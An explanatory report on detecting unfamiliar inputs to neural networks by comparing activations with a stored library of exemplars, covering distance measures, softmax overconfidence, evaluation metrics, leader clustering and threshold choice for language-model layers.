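# Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a library of stored neural network activations

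## Hidden activations and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many small arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps come from training on examples. The network tends to work well on inputs that resemble the examples and can fail on inputs that don't, and when it fails, its answer usually looks ordinary. Researchers have therefore built monitors that run alongside a network and try to detect unfamiliar inputs. Some of these monitors keep a library of numbers computed inside the network on ordinary inputs, and compare the numbers from each new input with those in the library.

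### Layers and activations

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, one number per neuron. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) describe the simplest design in a tutorial on monitoring networks. In this design, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

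An activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. For example, a layer of three neurons might receive a three-pixel image with brightnesses (3, 1, 2). The first neuron has weights (1, 0, −1), so it computes 3 − 2 = 1. The second has weights (1, −1, 0) and computes 3 − 1 = 2. The third has weights (0, 0, 1) and copies the last pixel, 2. The layer's activation for this image is therefore the vector (1, 2, 2). A second image, (4, 3, 2), gives the activation (2, 1, 2). A third image, (1, 3, 2), makes the first two sums negative. The ReLU replaces both with zero, so the activation is (0, 0, 2).

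Layers between the input and the final output are hidden layers, and real ones are much wider than this. The small digit classifier in Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, had 256 neurons per layer. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* that the activations in modern image networks easily exceed a million numbers, so their method compresses them first. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one activation per token, so a single sentence yields many activations.

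Two photographs of dogs can differ in nearly every pixel, so comparing raw inputs is often useless. Comparing activations works better if the network has already grouped the inputs by what they depict. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) explicitly assume that, in layers close to the output, inputs of the same class produce similar vectors and inputs of different classes produce different ones. In their toy network, the first value in the hidden layer lies between 0.3 and 0.52 for every training input of one class, and between 0 and 0.04 for the other. Classes separate less cleanly in real networks, but every method that measures distances between activations relies on some version of this assumption.

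### Measuring the distance between two activations

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. For the activations (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the differences are −1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, so the distance is √2, about 1.41.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is calculated by multiplying their matching numbers, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the two lengths. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the sum is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8 and each length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

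Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can give different nearest vectors. The vector (2, 4, 4) is twice (1, 2, 2), so their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum. But their Euclidean distance is 3, more than double the distance from (1, 2, 2) to (2, 1, 2).

People commonly turn the similarity into a distance by taking 1 minus the cosine. As Schubert (2021) explains in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, this "cosine distance" is not a true metric because it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point can never be shorter than the direct route. For three arrows in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two steps through the middle arrow add up to only about 0.59. Many fast search programs use the triangle inequality to skip stored vectors without measuring them, so they can miss the true nearest neighbour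 when the inequality fails.

The fix is to rescale every vector to length 1, which puts it on a sphere of radius 1, and then take the straight-line distance between the two points. That distance equals √(2(1 − cosine)). For the two activations above, it is √(2 × 1/9), about 0.47. For the arrows, it is 1.41 directly and 1.53 by the detour, so the detour is longer, as it should be. This distance ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine distance, so the nearest stored vector stays the nearest. The scales differ, however, so a cut-off of 0.3 on one is not equivalent to 0.3 on the other.

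### Why a digit classifier has an answer for every letter

A classifier for handwritten digits has ten outputs, one for each digit, and none for inputs that aren't digits. Given an image of the letter A, it still computes ten scores, and the program reports the digit with the highest one.

A classifier can report high confidence even when an input matches every class badly. The last step of most classifiers is the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each class's score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. The largest result is usually called the network's confidence. If three classes have scores of 4, 1 and 0, the softmax gives the first class 94%. If the scores are −6, −9 and −10, which indicate a bad match with every class, the first class still gets 94%, because only the gaps between scores affect the result.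 The exponential also grows fast, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, so a modest gap is enough to give one class most of the total.

Training does not fix this. It raises the probability of the correct digit on pictures of digits, and the training data usually contains no letters. Henzinger and colleagues note more generally that networks are not trained to lower their confidence on novel inputs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then tested it on inputs that were not digits. Its average confidence was 86% on handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, 92% on typeface characters, and 91% on one kind of random noise. Cheng and colleagues gave MNIST classifiers 10,000 pictures of clothing, and the classifiers labeled about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of 0.95 or more.

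Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Under a very mild condition, multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. But when Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images and then forced the pixels back into the legal range, an ordinarily trained digit classifier still gave 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects similar warnings from papers published between 2016 and 2024.

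Confidence can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, average confidence was 99.1% on digits and 82.1% on handwritten letters, so letters do tend to score lower. But the scores for digits and letters overlap, and judging how bad the overlap is requires care in defining what a monitor should catch and how to count its failures.

### New, rare, altered and wrong

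An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the reference data, usually the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Cheng and colleagues remark that the field defines the term OOD ambiguously, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) splits the changes it covers into semantic shift, where the classes are new, and covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. A classifier trained on photographs of cats faces a covariate shift when it receives a sketch of a cat, which still has a correct label. The clearest example of an input from a new source is a letter shown to a digit classifier, which has no correct label for it.

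An input can be normal but rare, and its rarity depends on the collection it is compared with. Some people write a seven with a bar through it, but such sevens are uncommon in MNIST, and *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) found them among the digits with the lowest "commonality" scores. After the experimenters added 4,000 rare sevens to the data, barred sevens appeared less often among the lowest-scoring digits, and two appeared among the most typical sevens.

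Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has altered to cause an error. Hein and colleagues searched for harmful changes to MNIST test digits of at most 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence on the altered digits was 99.9%, higher than on the untouched ones, so a monitor that flags low confidence would tend to miss them. Yang and colleagues classify adversarial examples as a covariate shift, while Capelli and colleagues list them as a separate problem from OOD inputs and misclassified normal ones.

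Finally, networks make mistakes on ordinary inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier got 169 of the 10,000 MNIST test images wrong (1.69%), although nobody had tampered with them and they came from the same source as the training data. Its average confidence on those 169 images was 86%, the same as on the Omniglot characters, so average confidence does not distinguish ordinary mistakes from unfamiliar inputs.

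These categories overlap because mistakes are defined by the network's answer, so an input that is novel, rare or tampered with can also be one the network gets wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes an oddly drawn 5 that a classifier took for a 0. The detector flagged it as OOD because it lay in a sparse part of the activation space, and the paper counts this as a correct detection. If the 5 came from the same source as the training digits, it was a rare in-distribution input and the alarm was false by the definition above, though still useful because the classifier's answer was wrong.

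Engineers who monitor safety-critical systems have started to treat the two aims as separate jobs. One example is *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), whose test case is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The paper distinguishes OOD inputs from inputs outside the "model scope", which are those on which a particular network performs unacceptably, whether or not they are OOD. Drawing on earlier work, it describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for error, because networks get some OOD inputs right and some in-distribution inputs wrong.

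### AUROC and FPR95

Most monitors reduce each input to one number, which we call a novelty score if it rises as the input looks less familiar. Here are ten made-up scores, five from digits and five from letters, in order.

| Novelty score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | digit | digit | digit | digit | letter | letter | digit | letter | letter | letter |

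AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Five letters and five digits make 25 pairs. The letters that scored 8, 9 and 10 each outscore all five digits, which accounts for 15 pairs. The letters that scored 5 and 6 each outscore every digit except the one that scored 7, which adds 8 more. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92, where 0.5 is the level expected from random scores and 1 means every letter outscores every digit.

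FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the fraction of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. With only five digits, the monitor must accept all five, so it accepts every input that scores 7 or less. That includes the letters that scored 5 and 6, so the FPR95 is 2/5, or 0.4. If the digit that scored 7 had scored 4.5 instead, the AUROC would be 1 and the FPR95 would be 0.

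Papers define FPR95 in opposite directions. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the definition just given, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) describes it as the rate at which in-distribution inputs get flagged as OOD. On the ten scores, a monitor that must catch at least 95% of the letters has to flag every input scoring 5 or higher. This also flags one digit in five, so the "FPR95" drops to 0.2 with no change in the monitor. AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive. But, as *What Information Matters?* also mentions, AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is when OOD inputs are rare, since even a small share of false alarms among many normal inputs can outnumber the correct detections.

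By these measures, low confidence is a weak warning that an input is unfamiliar. Using low confidence as the novelty score, Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 0.96 for digits against Omniglot characters and 0.85 against typeface characters. Hein and colleagues got 0.883 against handwritten letters, with an FPR95 of 0.374, which means that a monitor that accepts 95% of digits would also accept more than a third of the letters. On the altered digits the AUROC was 0.358, which is worse than random guessing (0.5).

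Confidence depends only on the final scores, and the softmax discards their overall level. The hidden layers contain much more information, and a monitor can compare their activations with those the network produced on earlier inputs. Rumbelow (2026) calls these earlier activations exemplars in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

A detector can keep a library of the network's normal activations, adding a new one only when it differs enough from those already stored. For each input, the detector measures the distance from its activation to the nearest stored example and treats a large distance as a possible sign that the input is unfamiliar.

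## Building a library of activations

To build a library, a program runs the network on reference data, usually the training set or text like it, and processes the activations one at a time. It stores the first activation as an exemplar. For each later activation, it measures the distance to every exemplar and finds the nearest. If that distance is within a fixed limit, called the novelty threshold, the program adds one to the nearest exemplar's count and discards the activation. Otherwise, it stores the activation as a new exemplar with a count of one.

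Every activation in the reference data therefore lies within the threshold of some exemplar, because it either matched an existing exemplar or became a new one. Any two exemplars lie more than the threshold apart, because the program would have discarded the later one if they were closer.

The exemplars also divide the space of possible activations into regions, forming a Voronoi partition. Each region contains the activations closer to its exemplar than to any other. The outermost regions are unbounded, so an activation very far from every exemplar still falls in some region. A monitor therefore needs to know how far away the nearest exemplar is, as well as which one it is. When a new exemplar is added, it takes over part of its neighbours' regions, but the program doesn't reassign the activations already counted there. An exemplar's count may therefore include activations that are now closer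 to a different exemplar.

### Storing exemplars as weights

*Library network, a possible path to explainable neural networks* (Lee, 2019) builds this rule into a small one-layer network. The program first rescales each activation to length 1. To store an activation, it adds an output neuron and copies the rescaled numbers into that neuron's incoming weights. For any later rescaled activation, the neuron's weighted sum is its cosine similarity to the stored activation. A single pass through the layer therefore gives the similarity to every stored activation.

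Lee sets a minimum similarity, θ, where the rule above sets a maximum distance, so raising the threshold makes the library larger instead of smaller. An activation is novel if the highest output is below θ. Of the three toy activations from the previous section, the program stores two when θ is 0.8. It stores (1, 2, 2), discards (2, 1, 2), whose similarity to the stored vector is 0.89, and then stores (0, 0, 2), whose similarity is only 0.67. When θ is 0.9, it stores all three.

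Lee built separate libraries for several layers of a digit classifier and of a 44-layer network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. In the digit classifier, earlier layers generally produced larger libraries at the same θ, which suggests that activations are more alike in layers closer to the output. In the photograph network, activations varied much more in some layers than in others, so Lee had to use widely different values of θ.

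### Centring activations from language models

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin, the point where every number is zero. If all the activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, the angles between them are small and they all look alike. This happens in a language model's residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its result. Rumbelow subtracts this shared offset before comparing activations, citing work on it by Ethayarajh (2019) and by Timkey and van Schijndel (2021).

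Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the offset is (10, 0). The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) differ from the offset in opposite directions, but their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, which corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. Subtracting the offset leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are 180 degrees apart.

A tighter threshold on the original vectors would not have the same effect as centring. The activations (10, 1) and (10, 4) differ from the offset in the same direction, so the angle between them is zero after centring. Before centring it is about 16 degrees, while the angle between (10, 1) and (10, −1) is about 11 degrees. Any threshold that lets (10, 4) join (10, 1) therefore also lets (10, −1) join.

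Rumbelow estimates the centre from a calibration sample of activations. The program rescales each activation to length 1 and averages the results to get a common direction. The centre points in this direction, and its length is the average distance the original activations extend along it. For the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), the centre is (10, 0). The centre then stays fixed for the rest of the build and for every input the library later handles.

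After subtracting the centre, the program rescales again, which discards how far each activation lay from the centre. The activations (10, 1), (10, 4) and (10, 400) all become (0, 1). A monitor that uses this library would therefore report a perfect match for an activation that lies in a familiar direction but a hundred times farther from the centre than usual. Rumbelow acknowledges this loss of magnitude, notes that the method also works with other distances, and leaves the comparison with Euclidean distance to future work.

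### Building in batches

Computers compare many vectors at once much faster than one after another, so Rumbelow's program works in batches. In her main builds, a batch holds 128 passages of 128 tokens each, or 16,384 activations. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It centres every activation and rescales it to length 1.
2. It compares the whole batch with the current exemplars and assigns each activation within the threshold to its nearest exemplar.
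3. It applies the one-at-a-time rule to the leftovers, so the first leftover becomes an exemplar and each later one either joins a new exemplar or becomes one.
4. It updates the counts and other statistics.
5. It stops if the batch added no exemplars, a state called saturation, and otherwise reads the next batch.

If the program takes the leftovers in their original order, batching produces the same exemplars as the one-at-a-time rule. In both, an activation becomes an exemplar only if it is farther than the threshold from every exemplar stored before it. The exemplars' counts can differ slightly, because batching may assign an activation to an old exemplar even when a new one from the same batch is closer.

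For each exemplar, the program also keeps the text that produced it, the average of the activations that joined it, and the mean and variance of those activations' distances from the exemplar. The program sets the threshold, which largely determines the size of the library, from the distances between pairs of activations in the calibration sample.

### Earlier versions of the rule

The rule is much older than its use on hidden activations. Rumbelow identifies it as leader clustering and cites John Hartigan's 1975 book *Clustering Algorithms*. This report calls leaders exemplars. In the classic version, an item joins the first leader found within the threshold, even if another is closer. This saves comparisons without changing which items become leaders, but it makes the early clusters larger because each item is compared with their leaders first.

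Adaptive resonance theory, which Stephen Grossberg introduced in 1976, uses a similar rule for a different purpose, to let a network keep learning new patterns without losing old ones. Heins and Tauritz (1995), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART)*, explain its simplest network, ART-1, which handles patterns of 0s and 1s. ART-1 finds the stored pattern that best matches the input and calculates what fraction of the input's 1s that pattern shares. If the fraction is below a limit called the vigilance, the network tries the other stored patterns, and if they all fail, it stores the input as a new one. For example, the input 0110101 has four 1s, and the stored pattern 1100001 shares two of them, a fraction of 0.5. ART-1 would reject this match if the vigilance were 0.6. If it were 0.4, ART-1 would accept the match and cut the stored pattern down to the shared 1s, 0100001.

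Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen (1991), in *ART 2-A*, used cosine similarity for patterns with continuous values. Their system opens a new category when the similarity to the best match is below a vigilance limit, which is the same test as Lee's. It doesn't search the other stored patterns, because if the most similar one fails the test, the rest will too. Carpenter and colleagues contrast their system with leader clustering, where each category is permanently represented by its first input, the leader. In one version of ART 2-A, a new category starts as a copy of its first input but then shifts slowly towards later ones.

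*A Resource-Allocating Network for Function Interpolation* (Platt, 1991) added a second condition. Its network learns to predict a number, and it stores an input as a new unit only if the input is far from every stored centre and the network's prediction for it is badly wrong. Otherwise, the network makes small adjustments to its existing units, including their positions. The distance threshold starts large and shrinks during training, so the network learns the broad shape of a function before its details.

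In a test on a chaotic time series, Platt varied how large an error had to be before the network stored a unit. With no minimum, the network stored 189 units and had a normalised error of 0.055. With a minimum of 0.02, it stored 143 units and had an error of 0.054, so the extra 46 units did not improve accuracy. A library for novelty detection can't save space this way, because it has to cover ordinary inputs whether or not the network handles them well.

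In *A Real-Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot*, a conference paper from 2000, Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro used stored patterns to detect novelty. Their robot, which had 16 sonar sensors, travelled along a corridor and took a reading every 10 centimetres. A grid of 100 neurons grouped similar readings, and the response to each group faded as the robot encountered it again. By the sixth trial, nothing in the corridor produced a response. In a second, similar corridor, the robot responded only to the doorways, which were set deeper into the wall.

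Marsland and colleagues used a grid of fixed size, and they warn that such a grid can fill up, after which new stimuli pass as familiar. Leader clustering avoids this by adding exemplars as needed, but the library's final size isn't known in advance. The robot's filter could also lose its familiarity with a stimulus over time. After the experimenters opened a door and the robot habituated to it, the closed door gradually became novel again. A library built by the storage rule never drops an exemplar on its own, so if a faulty or malicious input gets into the reference data, later inputs like it will look familiar until somebody removes the exemplar.

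### Why exemplars stay fixed

Many clustering programs represent each cluster by the running mean of its members. A running mean can drift away from activations it once covered, although it seems more sensible than using the first member to represent all later ones.

Suppose activations are directions in a plane, the threshold is 30 degrees, and the program averages the angles in each cluster. An activation at 0 degrees starts a cluster. Activations then arrive at 25, 40, 50 and 58 degrees. Each is within 30 degrees of the current mean, so it joins the cluster, and the mean moves to 12.5, 21.7, 28.8 and finally 34.6 degrees. If the activation at 0 degrees appears again, it counts as novel because it is more than 30 degrees from the mean, even though it started the cluster. With fixed exemplars, the program stores the activations at 0 and 40 degrees, and every activation in the sequence stays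 familiar.

A moving representative may never settle, even when the same data is repeated. Heins and Tauritz placed a set of inputs around a circle and presented them repeatedly to a program that moved the nearest stored vector a fifth of the way towards each input. The program soon had two stored vectors, which moved slowly around the circle and eventually repeated the same loop indefinitely. ART-1 avoids this because its stored patterns can only lose 1s, so each can change only a limited number of times.

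Rumbelow found that running means often produced a few very large regions, which absorbed most of the data as their means approached the average of all activations. She also objects that a mean may not correspond to anything the network would produce. If half of a cluster's members point to 0 degrees and half to 50, their mean points to 25, where there may be no activations. A monitor that measured distance from this mean would rate a new activation at 25 degrees as perfectly typical. An exemplar is always a real activation, so a person can look up the text that produced it to learn what it represents.

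Moving the representatives does help with some tasks. Platt found that adjusting the centres reduced his network's error from 0.17 to 0.066, with about the same number of units. Rumbelow's results also favour means for describing a region. When she used regions to detect concepts in text, comparing activations with a region's mean worked better than using its exemplar at all five thresholds she tried. At one of them, the average AUROC was 0.937 with means and 0.832 with exemplars. Her program therefore uses fixed exemplars to decide what joins a region, and stores the mean separately as a summary.

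### How the order of the data changes the library

A weakness of fixed exemplars is that the library depends on the order in which activations arrive. For example, activations at 0, 25 and 50 degrees, again with a threshold of 30 degrees, can produce two different libraries. If they arrive in the order 0, 25, 50, the program stores 0, lets 25 join it, and stores 50 because it is 50 degrees from the only exemplar, so the library is {0, 50}. If they arrive in the order 25, 0, 50, the program stores 25 and both of the others join it, so the library is {25}.

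Now a new activation arrives at 60 degrees. The library {0, 50} classifies it as familiar because the nearest exemplar is 10 degrees away. The library {25}, built from the same network and reference data, classifies it as novel because its only exemplar is 35 degrees away.

The triangle inequality limits how large this effect can be. The exemplar at 50 degrees came from the reference data, so any library built from all the same data must contain an exemplar within 30 degrees of it. The new activation can therefore be at most 30 degrees farther from the other library than it is from {0, 50}. In general, changing the order of the data changes the distance to the nearest exemplar by no more than the novelty threshold. This bound holds for angles and Euclidean distance, but not for 1 minus the cosine, which doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The bound also requires both builds to read all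 the data, but Rumbelow's program stops at saturation, so builds in different orders can stop after reading different text.

A similar argument limits the size of the library. If some order of the data gives *K* exemplars at 30 degrees, then no order gives more than *K* at 60 degrees. All the data lie within 30 degrees of those *K* exemplars, and two activations within 30 degrees of the same exemplar are at most 60 degrees apart, so a library built at 60 degrees can't contain both.

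Rumbelow measured the effect of data order on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. She built libraries from the Pile, a large public collection of text, using five data orders at each of three thresholds. The centre stayed the same across the five orders. The libraries averaged about 4,900, 1,200 and 300 exemplars at the three thresholds. For each pair of libraries, she then matched the regions one to one so that the means of matched regions were as similar as possible overall. A region's stability is the average cosine similarity between its mean and the means of its matches in the other libraries.

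Rumbelow wanted to predict this stability from a single library, without building the other four. Her statistic is

*D* = log₁₀(count × coherence²).

The count is the number of activations that joined the region. The coherence is the length of the average of the members' centred and rescaled vectors. It is 1 if the vectors all point the same way and smaller if they spread out. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 has a *D* of log₁₀(250), or about 2.4, while one with five members and a coherence of 0.95 has a *D* of only about 0.65. The reasoning is that a large sample of similar vectors fixes the mean precisely, so the mean should change little if the activations arrive in a different order.

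The rank correlation between *D* and stability was about 0.68 at all three thresholds, where 1 would mean that *D* ranked the regions perfectly by stability and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. Most of this correlation comes from the count, whose logarithm alone had correlations of 0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.30 to 0.43 for coherence alone. The average matched cosine was 0.80 to 0.83, depending on the threshold, in the fifth of regions with the highest *D*, and 0.59 to 0.62 in the lowest fifth. These cosines correspond to angles of roughly 35 and 53 degrees, so even the more stable regions moved noticeably.

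These figures describe the means of regions, which depend less on order than the exemplars do. Rumbelow did not test how often changing the order turns a familiar activation into a novel one, which matters most for a monitor. She suggests setting aside the regions with low *D* before interpreting a library or comparing it with another. This could make novelty detection worse, because rare but normal inputs tend to fall in regions with few members. Deleting their exemplars would make a monitor more likely to flag inputs like the barred sevens in MNIST.

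### What a library costs to build

Building a library requires no training. The program runs the network forward on the reference data and compares the resulting activations with the exemplars. The number of comparisons grows with both the amount of data and the size of the library, so fine-grained libraries require far more computation than coarse ones. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow's coarsest library reached saturation with 203 exemplars after 344,064 activations (21 batches), and her finest with 20,295 exemplars after about 15.1 million activations (921 batches). The finest library has 100 times as many exemplars, but its upper limit on comparisons (activations times final exemplars) is more than 4,000 times as high.

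Even the larger figure represents little computation compared with running the model. Each activation has 2,304 numbers, so the finest library needed at most about 7 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. A model with two billion parameters needs roughly two billion multiplications per token, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ for the same text.

The finest library holds about 47 million numbers, which take up 187 megabytes at four bytes each. Keeping all 15.1 million activations would take about 139 gigabytes, more than 700 times as much.

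Rumbelow compares her method with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of learned directions. Researchers at Google trained the autoencoders in her comparison on 4 billion activations. One of her libraries, with 5,796 exemplars from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, took 3.6 million activations to build, about 1,100 times fewer. She cautions that this ratio does not measure the saving in computation, because the two methods do different work on each activation.

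## What the novelty threshold decides

A small novelty threshold produces a large library, in which each exemplar represents a narrow range of activations. The library has fewer exemplars when the threshold is large, so it can miss differences that matter. The threshold also determines how much data the program reads before it stops finding activations that count as new.

### Separation and coverage

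Let *r* be the threshold, measured as the straight-line distance between activations rescaled to length 1. The storage rule guarantees that any two exemplars are more than *r* apart (separation) and that every activation the program processed lies within *r* of an exemplar (coverage).

Mathematicians use the same construction to approximate a continuous surface with a finite set of points. Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, starts with any point on a sphere and keeps adding points that are at least a fixed distance from all the earlier ones, until no such point remains. Every point on the sphere is then within that distance of a chosen one. A library covers the reference data but may not cover the next input, because the program can choose only from the activations it receives.

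Coverage limits the error from discarding most of the reference data. Suppose *r* is 0.3 and a new activation lies 0.9 from the nearest reference activation. Some exemplar lies within 0.3 of that reference activation, so by the triangle inequality the new activation is at most 1.2 from that exemplar. It is also at least 0.9 from every exemplar, because exemplars are reference activations. The distance to the nearest exemplar can therefore exceed the distance to the nearest reference activation by up to *r*, but it can't be smaller.

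### How many exemplars can fit

Separation puts an upper limit on the size of the library, which Vershynin proves by comparing volumes. If an activation has *d* numbers and length 1, it is a point on the surface of a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions. Draw a small ball of radius *r*/2 around each of the *K* exemplars. No two of these balls overlap, because a shared point would be within *r*/2 of both exemplars, which would put the exemplars within *r* of each other. All the small balls also fit inside a large ball of radius 1 + *r*/2 around the origin. The volume of a ball in *d* dimensions is proportional to the *d*th power of its radius, so

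*K* × (*r*/2)^*d* ≤ (1 + *r*/2)^*d*.

Dividing both sides by (*r*/2)^*d* gives

*K* ≤ (1 + 2/*r*)^*d*.

For *r* = 0.5, the bound is 5^*d*, or 25 exemplars in two dimensions and 9,765,625 in ten.

The bound is loose even in two dimensions, where the activations lie on a circle. Exemplars more than 0.5 apart are separated by more than about 29 degrees, so at most 12 fit. If activations arrive from all around the circle, the program will eventually add an exemplar in any gap wider than about 58 degrees, so the library ends up with at least 7. The exact number depends on the order of the data.

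### Why real libraries are far smaller

One of Rumbelow's libraries, from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, has a threshold of 0.78 in cosine distance. This corresponds to an angle of 77 degrees, or a straight-line distance of 1.25. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, the bound for this threshold is a number with 957 digits, far larger than the library's 5,796 exemplars.

Most pairs of directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are very close to 90 degrees apart, so an angle of 77 degrees is a stricter threshold than it sounds. The cosine similarity of two random directions in this space averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. To join a region in this library, an activation needs a similarity of at least 0.22 to the exemplar, more than ten standard deviations above that average. If the model's activations had pointed in random directions, the program would almost certainly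 have stored all 3.6 million it read, but it stored only about one in 625.

The coverage guarantee is still weak at this threshold. Two unrelated directions are about 1.41 apart in a straight line, so an activation within 1.25 of an exemplar may be only slightly similar to it. At a distance of 1.25, the similarity is 0.22, and only about 5% of the activation's squared length lies along the exemplar's direction.

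Real activations need so few exemplars partly because they occupy a small part of the available space. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the hidden states of language models, from the first layer onwards, as lying near a low-dimensional manifold, a curved surface that may have far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a winding road crosses a two-dimensional map, but a single number gives any position along it. The number of exemplars needed to cover the surface depends on the surface's dimension, so vectors with more entries don't necessarily require a larger library.

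Kégl's *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Packing Numbers* uses this relationship in reverse, to estimate the dimension of a data set. A packing number is the largest number of points one can choose from the data while keeping them a given distance apart. Halving a small distance roughly doubles the packing number for data on a curve, quadruples it for data on a surface, and multiplies it by about 2^*D* for *D*-dimensional data, so one can estimate *D* by counting at two distances. Library sizes at two thresholds give a rough version of the same estimate, but only when both thresholds are small compared with the spread of the data, and Rumbelow's are too large.

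An estimate of dimension also depends on which activations it includes. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) found that activations stay near low-dimensional manifolds while a model processes a prompt, in every model it examined. But a library combines activations from thousands of passages. If each passage's activations stay near a low-dimensional manifold but these manifolds run in different directions, the whole library can have many more dimensions than any one of them. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) raises this problem. For an image network, the data set at each layer is one activation per image, but for a language model, researchers have to decide which activations make up the data set.

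### Choosing the threshold from pairwise distances

No single threshold suits every layer, even within one network. Lee defines the threshold as a minimum similarity, and tried eight values from 0.18 to 0.34 for the first layer of the photograph network and eight from 0.80 to 0.94 for the last. Depending on the threshold, an activation could join an exemplar at most 70 to 80 degrees away in the first layer, but at most 20 to 37 degrees away in the last.

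The values don't rise steadily through the network. For the three blocks of layers in between, Lee used 0.64 to 0.78 in the first, 0.48 to 0.62 in the second, and 0.50 to 0.64 in the third. Lee concluded from the library sizes that activations in the first of these blocks were more alike than anywhere else in the network. The comparison with the last layer is weak, because a stricter threshold there would have produced more exemplars even if the activations had been equally alike.

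Rumbelow chooses thresholds by percentile instead. Her program measures the distances between pairs of activations in a sample. A threshold at the 10th percentile is the distance that 10% of pairs fall within, so two activations picked at random from the sample have a 10% chance of being close enough for one to represent the other.

The table gives the sizes of ten libraries built from the Pile, five from layer 12 of the original Gemma-2-2B and five from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version. The last two columns show the layer-20 thresholds.

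| Percentile | Exemplars, layer 12 | Exemplars, layer 20 | Cosine distance, layer 20 | Angle, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,295 | 5,796 | 0.780 | 77° |
| 2 | 5,129 | 2,037 | 0.822 | 80° |
| 4 | 1,193 | 686 | 0.861 | 82° |
| 8 | 325 | 226 | 0.900 | 84° |
| 10 | 203 | 176 | 0.912 | 85° |

A small change in the threshold can change the size of the library a great deal. At layer 20, the angle changes by only eight degrees between the 1st and 10th percentiles, while the number of exemplars changes by a factor of 33. An engineer who picked a round number such as 0.8 or 0.9 for the cosine distance could get a library several times larger or smaller than intended. Percentiles make the threshold easier to set because they spread this narrow range of distances over a wider scale.

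Percentiles also adjust for differences in scale between layers. If one layer's activations were another's multiplied by ten, the same percentile would give a Euclidean threshold ten times as large, and the two libraries would have the same exemplars apart from scale.

Libraries built at the same percentile can differ greatly in size, because the percentile depends on how many pairs of activations are close, not on how those pairs are arranged. Suppose two layers each produce 1,000 activations, and any two activations are 0.2 apart if they belong to the same group and 1 apart otherwise. In layer A, the activations form ten groups of 100, so 9.9% of pairs are close. In layer B, one group contains 316 activations and the other 684 are isolated, so about 10% of pairs are close. The 5th percentile of the pairwise distances is 0.2 in both layers. The program stores ten exemplars for layer A, one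 per group, and 685 for layer B, one for the group and one for each isolated activation.

Rumbelow's libraries show a milder version of this effect. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, the 4th percentile gives nearly the same threshold at layer 4 (0.859) as at layer 20 (0.861), but the library has 491 exemplars at layer 4 and 686 at layer 20. The table also shows libraries growing at different rates, since halving the percentile roughly quadruples the library at layer 12 but only triples it at layer 20. However, those two columns come from different versions of the model as well as different layers.

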